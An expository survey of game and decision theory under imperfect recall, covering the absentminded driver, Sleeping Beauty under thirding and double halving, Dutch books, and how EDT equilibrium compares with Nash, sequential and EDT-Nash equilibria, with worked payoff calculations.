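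*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) takes a position between assuming that a player controls only one action and assuming that she controls all her future actions. In its example, a player can take 3 immediately or gamble. If she gambles, she sees chance draw l or r with equal probability, and can then stop and get 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the draw and chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 after l, Right pays 6 after r, and the wrong choice pays nothing. Her best plan is to gamble, stop after l, go on after r and choose Right, which earns ½ · 2 + ½ · 6 = 4 on average.

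When she sees l, she would like to go on and choose Left for 5. But by the time she makes that choice, she will have forgotten the draw. Under her plan she gets there only after r, so she will infer that the draw was r and choose Right. Battigalli concludes that she can change only her current action and her plans for information sets that the original plan never reaches. She can change those plans because, if she reached one of those sets, she would know that something had changed.

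Every optimal strategy passes this test, and under perfect recall only optimal strategies do. The test therefore rules out the EDT equilibrium in which a player with perfect memory goes left for a payoff of 1 because she plans to go left again at an information set she never reaches. Under the test, she can revise both choices together. If she forgets her first move, she always reaches the second information set, so going left twice still passes.

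Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that Battigalli's rule suits teams that communicate badly, but they gave a counterexample. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Likewise, a forgetful person may lose the details of what she saw but remember what she decided to do. The game tree shows what she knows about her position, but not whether she will still remember a new decision when she next has to act.

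Lipman denied that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees her situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agreed. The choice between the causal and evidential rules makes little difference to a lone driver who can randomize and can plan in the bar, because she can pick an optimal strategy there and neither rule will give her a reason to abandon it on the road. The rules can lead to different results if she starts from a bad plan, such as "always exit" on the highway, or if she faces an opponent who responds to what she does.

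## Which beliefs fit an EDT equilibrium?

The definition of EDT equilibrium compares payoffs calculated before the game. A player in the middle of a game might prefer to form a belief about her current position, calculate her expected payoff given each action, and choose the best action. Whether this gives the same equilibria depends on how she forms the belief, and there are two competing rules for absentminded players.

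### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know this disagreement from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings look the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

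"Halfers" answer ½, because Sleeping Beauty always knew that she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer ⅓, because only a third of awakenings would follow heads if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times.

In the language of game trees, the awakenings form one information set, which play visits once after heads and twice after tails.

### Thirding and double halving

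Thirding weights each visit by its probability. If the player follows μ and finds herself at I, she believes that she is at node h with probability

P_T(h | μ, I) = P(h | μ) / F(I | μ),

where F(I | μ) is the sum of P(h | μ) over all nodes h in I. This sum is the expected number of visits to I, so it can be greater than 1. For Beauty it is ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 3/2, and each of the three possible awakenings gets probability ½ ÷ 3/2 = ⅓.

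Double halving weights each complete play by its probability. For a leaf z whose path passes through I, the player believes that she is on the way to z with probability

P_D(z | μ, I) = P(z | μ) / P(I | μ),

where P(I | μ) is the probability that play visits I at least once. Leaves whose paths miss I get probability zero. Beauty is certain to wake at least once, so heads and tails keep their probabilities of ½.

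Piccione and Rubinstein introduced both rules for games in 1997, under the names "consistency" and "Z-consistency". Their version of double halving also gives a probability for each visit, by dividing a play's probability equally among its visits to I, so Beauty's two tails awakenings get ¼ each. They worked with thirding but had no firm view on which rule was right. If no play visits I more than once, the two rules give the same beliefs, because both reduce to ordinary conditional probability.

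A double halver is so called because her probability of heads is ½ both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. The standard rule for learning from evidence is to cross out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescale the rest. If Beauty starts with ½ for the heads awakening and ¼ for each tails awakening, crossing out Tuesday raises her probability of heads to ⅔. A double halver doesn't follow this rule. She applies the formula again to the two Monday awakenings, and because one lies on the heads play and the other on the tails play, she stays at ½.

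### Why double halving gives the same equilibria

Suppose that play reaches I with positive probability under μ, and that the player considers switching to a randomized action α there. Under the evidential rule, she assumes that she plays α at every visit, so she evaluates the strategy μ[I→α]. (If there are other players, their strategies stay fixed and act like chance moves.) With double halving, her expected utility is

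V(α) = Σ P(z | μ[I→α]) · u(z) / P(I | μ[I→α]),

where the sum runs over the leaves whose paths pass through I. A switch at I, as we saw, changes neither the probability of reaching I nor anything in the plays that miss it. The denominator is therefore P(I | μ), whatever α is, and the plays that miss I contribute a fixed amount K to her ex ante utility. The plays that pass through I contribute the numerator of V(α), which equals P(I | μ) · V(α). Hence

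U(μ[I→α]) = P(I | μ) · V(α) + K.

Since P(I | μ) is positive and neither it nor K depends on α, the same randomized actions maximize both sides. A profile is therefore an EDT equilibrium in the ex ante sense if and only if it passes the evidential test with double halving at every information set that play reaches. The ex ante condition holds automatically at unreached sets, and the belief-based definition imposes no condition there.

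Tewolde and colleagues prove this equivalence for single-player games. They trace it to the 2022 working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself, such as where or when one is.)

To see the formula at work, take the driver who earns 0 at the first exit, 4 at the second and 1 if she passes both. Let her toss a fair coin in the bar to decide between driving and taking a taxi, which is worth 2. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her ex ante utility is

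½ · (4p − 3p²) + 1.

At an exit, she knows that she is driving, and her double-halving expected utility is 4p − 3p². In the bar, her expected utility also includes a factor of ½, the probability of reaching an exit, and a 1 from the taxi. She chooses p = ⅔ both in the bar and on the road.

The result requires her to attach payoffs to complete plays. Suppose that she drives for certain and continues with probability ⅔. Under double halving, she assigns probability ⅓ to leaving at the first exit, 2/9 to leaving at the second and 4/9 to passing both. Her expected payoff is then 4/3, which is also the plan's value in the bar. If she instead worked out her position first, she would assign probability ⅔ to being at the first exit and ⅓ to being at the second. Her plan is worth 4/3 from the first exit onwards and 2 from the second, so she would calculate an expected payoff of ⅔ · 4/3 + ⅓ · 2 = 14/9.

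The two answers differ because double halving makes her belief about her position depend on random draws she has yet to make. Half of the probability it gives to being at the first exit comes from plays that end there, although she leaves at each exit with probability only ⅓. That is hard to defend as a belief about a future draw. But it doesn't affect her choice under the evidential rule, because the shares of a play's probability that double halving assigns to different exits add up to that play's full probability.

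With thirding, the driver's plan seems to gain value once she is on the road. In the bar, she would accept 4/3 to give up the trip. At an exit, she would refuse the same offer, because the trip's expected value under thirding is 8/5. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this puzzle, which Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern had raised, in their reply to the 1997 symposium.

### What goes wrong with thirding

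An evidential reasoner who uses thirding gets the driver's problem wrong. If she continues with probability p, she expects to pass or take 1 + p exits, so thirding gives probability 1/(1 + p) to the first exit and p/(1 + p) to the second. From the first exit, she expects 4p − 3p². From the second, she expects 4 − 3p. Her overall expectation is

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = 2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p).

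Setting the derivative to zero gives 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, so p is about 0.53. Before the trip, this strategy is worth about 1.28, less than the optimal 4/3.

The mistake is easier to see if one writes the expectation as a product of two factors:

[2p/(1 + p)] · (4 − 3p).

The first factor should be the probability p that she gets past the first exit, and the second is her average payoff if she does. Thirding replaces p with 2p/(1 + p) because it counts a play with two visits twice. At p = ⅔, this makes her 80% confident that she is on a play that gets past the first exit, which gives her too much reason to exit for the 4 rather than continue.

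In this calculation, her belief about her position changes with the strategy she considers. She could instead keep the belief that fits her current strategy. If a is her probability of being at the first exit, she then chooses p to maximize

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

which gives p = (7a − 3)/(6a) as long as this is not negative. For her to be content with her current strategy, the belief must also fit it, so a = 1/(1 + p). Substituting this gives p = 4/9. She exits with probability 5/9, as under the single-self assumption, which Lipman also describes. This is worse still, at about 1.19.

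Piccione and Rubinstein suggested that the trouble arises partly because "being at the second exit" isn't a "state" in Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision. A state is something the decision maker is uncertain about but cannot affect by her choice, and how likely she is to be at the second exit depends on what she does at the first. Under double halving, the probabilities of individual plays also depend on her choice, but she divides by the probability of reaching the set, which her choice doesn't affect, whereas thirding divides by the expected number of visits, which depends on what she chooses.

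The fit is reversed under the causal rule. The causal test weights the effect of changing the action at one visit by the probability that the visit occurs, and thirding weights visits the same way. A causal reasoner who uses double halving no longer finds the optimal strategy stable. At p = ⅔, she thinks she is at the first exit with probability ⅔, so continuing once is worth ⅔ · 2 + ⅓ · 1 = 5/3, while exiting is worth ⅓ · 4 = 4/3. She settles at p ≈ 0.74, where the two values are equal.

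| | Thirding | Double halving |
|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | p = 0.67, worth 1.33 | p = 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Evidential rule, belief moves with the choice | p = 0.53, worth 1.28 | p = 0.67, worth 1.33 |

A game by James Shaw illustrates the double counting. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. Suppose she can't randomize, so she always presses the same button. She is paid once for the whole experiment. After heads, Left pays 400 and Right pays 200. After tails, Left pays 100 and Right pays 200. Always pressing Left is worth 250 on average, against 200 for Right. But an evidential thirder gives heads a probability of 1/5, so she values Left at 160 and presses Right. With double halving, she values Left at 250 and presses Left.

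### Bets that Beauty is sure to lose

Many philosophers have tried to settle the dispute with Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of which a person would accept on its own, that together lose her money whatever happens. Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004. The version in Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, has these stakes:

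| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

On Sunday, everyone agrees that the first bet is fair. On waking, a halfer who considers only the bet in front of her thinks she is equally likely to win or lose 10, so she is willing to take that bet too. A small change to the stakes would make her strictly prefer to accept both. If she accepts both, she loses 5 however the coin lands.

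Piccione and Rubinstein found a similar problem in 1997. In a game with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, a player who uses double halving accepts an offer to win 1.10 if she is on the branch with one visit and lose 1 otherwise. If she gets the offer at every visit, she wins 1.10 or loses 2 with equal probability.

Both arguments assume that she evaluates one bet at a time. Building on an observation by Frank Arntzenius, Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that an evidential halfer would turn down Hitchcock's second bet. She assumes that if she accepts it now, she also accepts it on any other awakening. She therefore expects that accepting would win her 10 after heads but lose her 20 after tails, which is a bad bet because she considers heads and tails equally likely.

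Rachael Briggs generalized this in 2010. Suppose that outcome W has probability P(W), that Beauty wakes N(W) times in it, and that a bet brings her X(W) each time she takes it. If she always accepts, her ex ante gain is

Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W).

She should accept if this is positive. The number of awakenings enters once, and there are two ways for her to include it:

- A causal thirder includes it in her belief, since she gives more probability to outcomes with more awakenings.
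- An evidential halfer includes it in the payoff, since she assumes that she takes the bet every time.
- A causal halfer leaves it out, so she falls for Hitchcock's bets.
- An evidential thirder includes it twice and gives W a weight proportional to P(W) · N(W)².

Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books, provided that Beauty has the same information each time she wakes. An evidential thirder can be Dutch-booked. If she is offered a bet on each awakening that loses 30 after heads and wins 10 after tails, she computes ⅓ · (−30) + ⅔ · 20, which is positive, and accepts. If she has also taken a Sunday bet that wins 25 after heads and loses 25 after tails, she loses 5 in either case.

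The person offering the bets must not know more than Beauty does. Hitchcock illustrated this with a faulty Dutch book against thirders, in which Beauty gets the second bet only on Monday. A causal thirder accepts it at odds based on a ⅔ probability of tails and loses overall. But whoever arranges the offers must know that it is Monday. If Beauty knows the arrangement, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so she lowers her probability of tails to ½ and declines.

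Some halfers take Briggs's result as a defense of their position. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) argues that Hitchcock's bets work only against a halfer who is also a causal decision theorist, and that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem. But Briggs's result could equally be used to defend thirders, since a thirder who follows causal decision theory is just as safe from such bets.

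### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer's own Dutch book is aimed at evidential reasoners, whether they are halfers or thirders. It uses a version of the problem in which Beauty sees different things on different days.

She wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, without remembering Monday on Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's color. If she wakes in a white room, there are three equally likely possibilities:

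- It is Monday, and tomorrow's room is grey.
- It is Monday, and tomorrow's room is black.
- It is Tuesday, and yesterday's room was black.

Halfers and thirders agree on these probabilities, because no play visits the white room twice or the black room twice. Before the experiment, Beauty can bet on the second coin landing "grey". In each white or black room, she can bet on "opposite".

| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
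|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The first bet is favorable. In the white room, a causal reasoner expects ⅔ · 9 − ⅓ · 24 = −2 from the second bet and declines it. An evidential reasoner may notice that black and white play the same role in the game. She then concludes that if she accepts in the white room, she also accepts in the black one, which raises her expected gain to ⅔ · 18 − ⅓ · 24 = 4. She therefore accepts the second bet, and the two bets together guarantee a loss.

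Conitzer attributes the mistake to a selection effect. When Beauty is in a white room, she counts the bets she makes in black rooms. But being in a white room rules out the case where she sees a black room and a grey one, which is the only case where betting in a black room loses. Before the experiment, she can see that always accepting the second bet loses 3 on average.

An EDT equilibrium avoids this Dutch book. The white and black rooms are different information sets, so an EDT deviation in the white room leaves her behavior in the black room unchanged. She makes the same calculation as the causal reasoner and gets −2. Multiplying this by ¾, the probability of seeing a white room at all, gives the ex ante loss of 1.5 from accepting there. The only EDT equilibrium is to decline in both rooms.

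Conitzer considers this way out and finds it unappealing. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the sides. Beauty likewise has no reason to think the color of the walls affects how she decides. The Dutch book also works if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same in the other room. It doesn't require memory loss, since two people who think alike, sit in separate rooms and share a bank account would accept the same losing bets.

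This is a stronger objection to evidential decision theory than to EDT equilibrium. EDT equilibrium is a solution concept, so its definition can hold behavior at other information sets fixed, and the equivalence with ex ante utility relies on this. But someone who also treats her choice as evidence about her behavior at other information sets will not always play an EDT equilibrium. This reasoning would even help her in the two-move coordination game, where every play visits both information sets, so finding herself at one of them rules out no plays. It misleads her in the colored rooms because some plays visit one room and not the other.

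Double halving also looks unstable when colors are added to the problem. In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", Beauty wakes once or twice as in the original problem, but sees a red or a blue piece of paper each time. A second coin decides which color she sees first, and if she wakes again, she sees the other color. A double halver lowers her probability of heads from ½ to ⅓ when she sees red, and would do the same if she saw blue, although the color has nothing to do with the first coin. Briggs counted this against halfing.

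However, her betting doesn't change if she holds her behavior at the other color fixed. Without the paper, she weighs a gain of 10 after heads against a loss of 20 after tails, at even odds. With it, she weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 10, but thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. The shift in her belief exactly offsets the change in what her choice covers after tails, which is now one awakening instead of two.

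### Good results don't prove a belief correct

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a causal thirder maximizes her ex ante payoff in every "additive" game, meaning one in which her actions don't affect later awakenings and each action adds a separate amount to the total. A causal halfer sometimes fails to do so in these games. But outside this class, a player can do badly for reasons unrelated to her beliefs, which is a reason for caution in inferring from the above that evidential reasoners ought to be double halvers and causal reasoners ought to be thirders.

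In his example, Beauty wakes exactly three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and 100 if she presses it three times. No coin is involved, and everyone agrees that she should think each day equally likely. Suppose she assumes that she presses the same button on both of the other days. By the causal calculation, pressing Right today then earns her 100 more than pressing Left, whether that button is Left or Right. So she always presses Right and gets 100, although always pressing Left would have earned her 200.

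Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 99%, Beauty plays the game just described. Otherwise, she plays a simple game in which she gets 100 each time she presses Left. If she has the probabilities right, she still presses Right, for an average of 99. If she swaps them and thinks the simple game has probability 99%, she presses Left and earns 201, so she does better with the false belief.

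In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work backwards from good policies to beliefs that would support them. They start from Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take that box alone. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, since her choice can't change what is inside. But if she thinks she may be a simulation run by the predictor, her choice might cause the opaque box to be filled.

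In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Thirding gives her a probability of ⅓ of being the simulation, so her expected gain from taking one box is ⅓ · 1,000,000 − ⅔ · 1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by 3/2, the expected number of times she faces the choice, gives $499,000, which is exactly the ex ante advantage of taking one box.

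Cooper and colleagues extend thirding to cases where other parts of the world only partly follow the player's policy, by giving more weight to the parts that respond to it more strongly. If the responses are smooth, every ex ante optimal policy is stable for a causal reasoner with these beliefs. If the responses can jump, there is a problem with only one optimal policy, which she would abandon under any belief rule that meets two modest conditions. The rule must allow that she might be any exact copy of herself that may exist, and it must give no probability to situations that can't arise.

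## How does an EDT equilibrium differ from a sequential equilibrium?

David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982 as a stricter version of Nash equilibrium for games that unfold in steps. A sequential equilibrium specifies players' beliefs as well as their strategies. It requires players to have sensible plans at every information set, including those that play never reaches, whereas an EDT equilibrium allows any plan at unreached information sets.

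### Two conditions and an empty threat

A sequential equilibrium consists of a profile μ and a system of beliefs β, which assigns a probability to each node of every information set. The probabilities within a set add up to 1. The pair must satisfy two conditions.

*Sequential rationality.* At every information set, the player who moves there has no better way to play the rest of the game. If player i moves at I, then for every strategy π_i of hers,

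Σ_{h in I} β(h) · U_i(μ | h) ≥ Σ_{h in I} β(h) · U_i(π_i, μ_−i | h),

where U_i(μ | h) is her expected payoff from h onwards.

*Consistency.* There is a sequence of profiles μ¹, μ², … that converges to μ, in which every action has positive probability, and

β(h) = lim P(h | μᵏ) / Σ_{h′ in I} P(h′ | μᵏ).

If play reaches I under μ, consistency requires beliefs to match the probabilities of the nodes. If play never reaches I, those probabilities are all zero, and the small mistakes in the sequence determine the beliefs. Suppose a firm stays out of a market, but its rival must plan a response to entry without knowing whether the entry is small or large. If the firm is twice as likely to make a small entry by mistake as a large one, the rival believes with probability ⅔ that the entry is small. A different ratio would support a different belief.

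A simpler entry game, with payoffs from an example by Lambert and colleagues, shows what sequential rationality rules out. The entrant's payoff is listed first and the incumbent's second.

```
Entrant:    out -> 1, 1      in -> incumbent moves
Incumbent:  share -> 2, 2    fight -> 0, 0
```

Suppose the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry. This is a Nash equilibrium because the entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by coming in, and the incumbent's plan doesn't lower its payoff when nobody enters. But if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would get 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so the threat is not credible. Sequential rationality requires the incumbent to share, and the entrant then comes in, so the only sequential equilibrium is "in, share".

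### Three differences

| | What a player may change | Where her choice must be optimal | Are beliefs part of the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT equilibrium | Her randomized action at one information set, at every visit | Effectively only where play goes | No |
| Nash equilibrium | Her whole strategy | Before the game | No |
| Sequential equilibrium | Everything she does from an information set onwards | At every information set | Yes |

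Since the empty threat is part of a Nash equilibrium, it is also part of an EDT equilibrium. If one person makes both moves and receives the entrant's payoffs, the plan "out, then fight" is still an EDT equilibrium but no longer a Nash equilibrium, because she could earn 2 by changing both choices.

With perfect recall, every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium. The first implication holds because a player in a sequential equilibrium continues optimally from each information set where she may make her first move, so no other strategy can do better ex ante. Neither converse holds, since the two-player entry game has a Nash equilibrium that isn't sequential, and its one-player version has an EDT equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

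With perfect recall, EDT equilibrium is weaker than sequential equilibrium because it doesn't rule out mistakes at information sets that play doesn't reach. The limit on how much a player can change at a time isn't the reason. By the one-step deviation principle, if no player can gain by changing one action at any information set, reached or not, then no player can gain by changing her whole continuation either.

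### A player who forgets what nature did

A player with imperfect recall may want to abandon her best plan once the game is under way. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) illustrates this with a game devised by Piccione and Rubinstein. Chance moves left or right with equal probability. The player sees the move and can stop for a payoff of 2. If she continues, she forgets what she saw and has to choose L or R.

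```
x1 {after left}:   stop -> 2    continue -> x3
x2 {after right}:  stop -> 2    continue -> x4
x3 {M}:            L -> 3       R -> -6
x4 {M}:            L -> -2      R -> 4
```

Her best plan is to stop after left, continue after right and choose R, which earns ½ · 2 + ½ · 4 = 3 on average. If chance moves left, the plan gives her 2, but she could get 3 by continuing and choosing L.

This game has no sequential equilibrium. The player's best plan from x1 is to continue and then choose L for certain, while from x2 it is to continue and then choose R for certain. She can't do both, because x3 and x4 are in the same information set, M. When she revises her plan at x1, the standard test lets her change her choice at M to do better at x3 and ignore the effect on x4. If she revised her plan only on the left branch and remembered doing so, she would play L at x3 and R at x4, which isn't a strategy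 in this game.

The game does have EDT equilibria, as every single-player game must. Let c and d be her probabilities of continuing after left and after right, and r her probability of R. Her ex ante utility is

U = 2 + ½c(1 − 9r) + ½d(6r − 4).

She wants to continue after left only if r is below 1/9, and after right only if r is above ⅔. At M, she prefers R if d is more than 1.5 times c. This leaves three kinds of EDT equilibrium:

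- she stops after left, continues after right and chooses R, for a utility of 3;
- she continues after left, stops after right and chooses L, for a utility of 2.5;
- she always stops and plans to choose R with any probability from 1/9 to ⅔, for a utility of 2.

The best plan passes the EDT test because she has to hold R fixed when she considers continuing at x1, and continuing would then earn her −6. The same restriction also lets the two worse plans pass.

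In games without absentmindedness, if a sequential equilibrium exists, it is also an EDT equilibrium. Sequential rationality rules out any gain from changing only the action at an information set that play reaches. The ex ante gain from such a change is the gain at the set multiplied by the probability of reaching it, so it cannot be positive either.

Even this can fail with absentmindedness. The driver with two exits has only one EDT equilibrium, the optimal strategy of exiting with probability ⅓. That strategy fails the standard test for sequential equilibrium, but exiting with probability 5/9, which follows from the single-self assumption, passes it. The standard definition therefore selects a strategy that isn't an EDT equilibrium, and Halpern and Pass's conclusion that the game has no sequential equilibrium is too strong.

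### Which kinds of forgetting are harmless?

In *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, Kline (2005) identifies two kinds of forgetting under which every sequential equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium.

A player has *occurrence memory* if she remembers everything she observed, though she may forget what she did. Formally, if one node in one of her information sets comes after another of her information sets, then every node in the first set comes after the second. *A-loss recall*, the condition that Čermák and colleagues used, also lets her forget observations, but only when she has forgotten an action of her own that would have distinguished the cases. Every player with occurrence memory has a-loss recall.

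Kline also considers perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria in games where every action must have some small minimum probability.

| Players' memory | Is every perfect equilibrium sequential? | Is every sequential equilibrium a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | Yes | Yes |
| Occurrence memory | Yes | Yes |
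| A-loss recall | Not always | Yes |
| Neither condition | Not always | Not always |

A perfect equilibrium is only a strategy profile, so the beliefs that a sequential equilibrium includes have to be added to it. A perfect equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium, whatever the players forget.

The two-move coordination game in which the player forgets her first move satisfies occurrence memory. She earns 1 by going left twice and 2 by going right twice. Going left twice is an EDT equilibrium but not a sequential equilibrium, because under sequential equilibrium she may also revise her second move when she chooses her first.

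The game with nature's move satisfies neither condition, because the player forgets something she saw but has not forgotten any action that would have revealed it. In such games, a sequential equilibrium can exist and still be suboptimal. Kline describes a game whose only sequential equilibrium earns 3/2, although another strategy earns 2. Chance goes to v or y with equal probability, and x and y share an information set. The following payoffs give that result.

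```
v {V}:  stop -> 2    continue -> x
x {W}:  L -> 3       R -> 0
y {W}:  L -> 0       R -> 2
```

At v, the player knows where she is and can get 3 by continuing and then choosing L, so sequential rationality at v requires her to do both. Under this plan, she considers x and y equally likely when she is at W, and L is better there, with an expected payoff of 3/2 against 1 for R. But if she stops at v and chooses R at W, she gets 2 regardless of the chance move. Both plans are EDT equilibria, but only the first, which has the lower expected payoff, is a sequential equilibrium.

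If the player, rather than chance, makes the opening move and R at y has a payoff of 4, the game has a-loss recall but no sequential equilibrium. Her best plan is to go to y and choose R. This plan never reaches v, but if she were at v, she would want to continue and choose L, and she can't choose both L and R with certainty at W. So although a-loss recall guarantees that every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, it doesn't guarantee that a sequential equilibrium exists.

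### Sequential equilibrium before the game

Halpern and Pass repair the definition of sequential equilibrium by evaluating strategies before the game starts. Each player commits in advance to a strategy that remains optimal at every information set. To test whether it is optimal, Halpern and Pass consider only changes that leave the player with a valid strategy.

To do this, they define an information set Y as coming after X if every node of Y follows some node of X. A player who revises her strategy at X may change what she does at X and at all sets after it. In the game with nature's move, M doesn't come after {x1}, because its node x4 follows x2, not x1. So at x1 she may change only whether she stops.

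This makes both the best plan and the plan worth 2.5 stable. If the player plans to choose L at M, she does better to stop at x2, and she can't change her choice at M from there. Halpern and Pass therefore add joint revisions, in which the player may change her strategy at any collection of information sets and everything after them. M comes after {x1} and {x2} taken together, so she can revise her choices at all three information sets at once and replace the plan worth 2.5 with the one worth 3. Only the plan worth 3 passes this test.

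Every sequential equilibrium in this sense is a Nash equilibrium, because one of the collections to test contains all of a player's information sets. With perfect recall, the new definition agrees with the old one. (Joint revisions would be unnecessary if every player had an opening information set that came before all her others, even one with a single available action, because she could revise the whole plan there.)

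The meaning of beliefs also changes. A belief at a node is now the probability that play reaches the node at some point, given that it reaches the information set. For the driver who continues with probability ⅔, the beliefs are 1 at the first exit and ⅔ at the second, which add up to more than 1 because she may reach both. Only the beliefs at nodes where play first enters the set have to sum to 1. The test starts from those nodes, so the driver evaluates a new strategy from the first exit and still has no reason to change from ⅔.

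Their existence result covers every finite game, but it requires a larger class of strategies called *behavioral strategy mixtures*, which are lotteries over behavioral strategies. The player draws one strategy before the game, remembers it, and randomizes at each information set as it prescribes. In the absentminded shoot-out, an even draw between "always left" and "always right" restores an equilibrium. The same draw also works when the shooter can tell her two picks apart. In games without absentmindedness, mixed strategies are enough to guarantee an equilibrium.

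It matters how much a player remembers about her own plan. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs in the game with nature's move so that a correct match always pays 3 and a wrong one −6. She can then earn 2.5 either by continuing only after left and choosing L, or by continuing only after right and choosing R. If she has forgotten which plan she picked when she reaches M, she can't work it out, so a cautious player might stop every time and take the 2.

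They also model a player who really can change her mind. With a small probability, chance gives her an opportunity to reconsider, and if she takes it, she remembers her new plan. As that probability goes to zero, the driver's best strategy approaches exiting with probability ⅓ normally and ⅔ after an opportunity to reconsider. Her strategy is consistent because the two situations are now different information sets.

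Hillas and Kvasov developed a similar concept that differs in what an absentminded player infers from her own mistakes. In an example by Halpern and Pass, a player chooses L for a payoff of 2 or R to continue. If she continues, she can choose r for a payoff of 1, or ℓ, which returns her to her first information set, where L now gives 0 and R gives 1.5. She should clearly play L at the start, but what should she plan to do if she finds herself at her second information set?

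Halpern and Pass treat her arrival at the second set as a slip. She still expects to play L next time, so she should choose r. On Hillas and Kvasov's approach, she infers that she is someone who plays R at the first set and will do so again, so she should choose ℓ. That inference is close to evidential reasoning. EDT equilibrium allows either plan, because play never reaches the second set.

### One visit at a time

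Lambert and colleagues keep ordinary behavioral strategies and instead restrict what a player can change. In their *multiselves sequential equilibrium*, a player may change her action only at a single visit to an information set, as in a CDT equilibrium, and her beliefs follow thirding. The equilibrium must be the limit of a sequence of profiles in which every action has positive probability, and the most a player can gain from such a change at any information set must shrink to zero along the sequence. These equilibria exist in every finite game. With perfect recall, they are exactly the sequential equilibria.

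Their extension of the game between the absentminded driver and the policeman shows what this adds. Before the highway, the driver can surrender, which gives both players 0, or try to escape. If she tries, the policeman can ram her car, which gives both −1, or let her drive on. On the highway, they play the original game, in which he loses whatever she gains.

In one Nash equilibrium, she surrenders because he plans to ram her. The threat is empty, since he would lose at most 1, and usually less, by letting her go. But there is no better equilibrium under the standard definition, because the highway part of the game has no Nash equilibrium and the whole game has no sequential equilibrium.

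The driver surrenders in every EDT equilibrium of the larger game. If play reached the highway with positive probability, the players' behavior there would have to be an EDT equilibrium of the highway game, which has none. In the multiselves sequential equilibrium, she tries to escape, he lets her drive on, and she gets away with probability 0.38.

### EDT-Nash equilibrium

Berker and colleagues tighten EDT equilibrium itself, so that players can no longer rely on bad plans at sets they could have reached. Fix the other players' strategies and consider strategies π¹, π², … for one player that give every action positive probability and converge to π. The strategy π is *EDT-limit-rational* if some such sequence satisfies

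[U(πᵏ[I→α]) − U(πᵏ)] / P(I | πᵏ) ≤ δᵏ

for every information set I that play reaches under πᵏ and every randomized action α there, where the numbers δᵏ are positive and shrink to zero.

The small mistakes bring play to sets that the player would otherwise avoid. The division gives the gain as evaluated at the set itself, using the double-halving rule. Without the division, almost any bad choice at a rarely reached set would be allowed, because the ex ante loss from it goes to zero along with the probability of reaching the set.

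An EDT-Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium in which each player's strategy leads to every node with the same probability as some EDT-limit-rational strategy. The two strategies may differ at information sets the player doesn't reach. As in a Nash equilibrium, a player can therefore plan badly for a situation that never arises, but only if a good plan would not have led her to play differently.

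The refinement removes the bad equilibrium in the game where memory hurts a single player. In that game, going left twice gives a payoff of 1. But a player who remembers her first move may go right and then left, for a small payoff of ε, because she plans to go right if she first goes left, which would give her 0.

Suppose she starts with left by mistake with probability 0.001 and still goes right afterwards with probability 0.999. Switching to left at that later set would raise her ex ante utility by 0.000999. Dividing this gain by the 0.001 probability of reaching that set gives 0.999. As the probabilities of mistakes approach 0, the ex ante gain also approaches 0 but the quotient approaches 1, so her strategy isn't EDT-limit-rational.

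She can't keep the equilibrium by choosing a better plan at the information set she avoids. If she planned to go left there, she would earn close to 1 instead of ε by also going left at her first information set. Play always reaches that first set, so she would deviate there. The only remaining equilibrium is to go left twice.

Berker and colleagues define the *value of recall* as a player's utility with perfect recall divided by her utility without it. In this example, the value of recall is ε for the worst EDT equilibria, and ε can be arbitrarily close to zero. For EDT-Nash equilibria, the value of recall is never below 1 in a single-player game.

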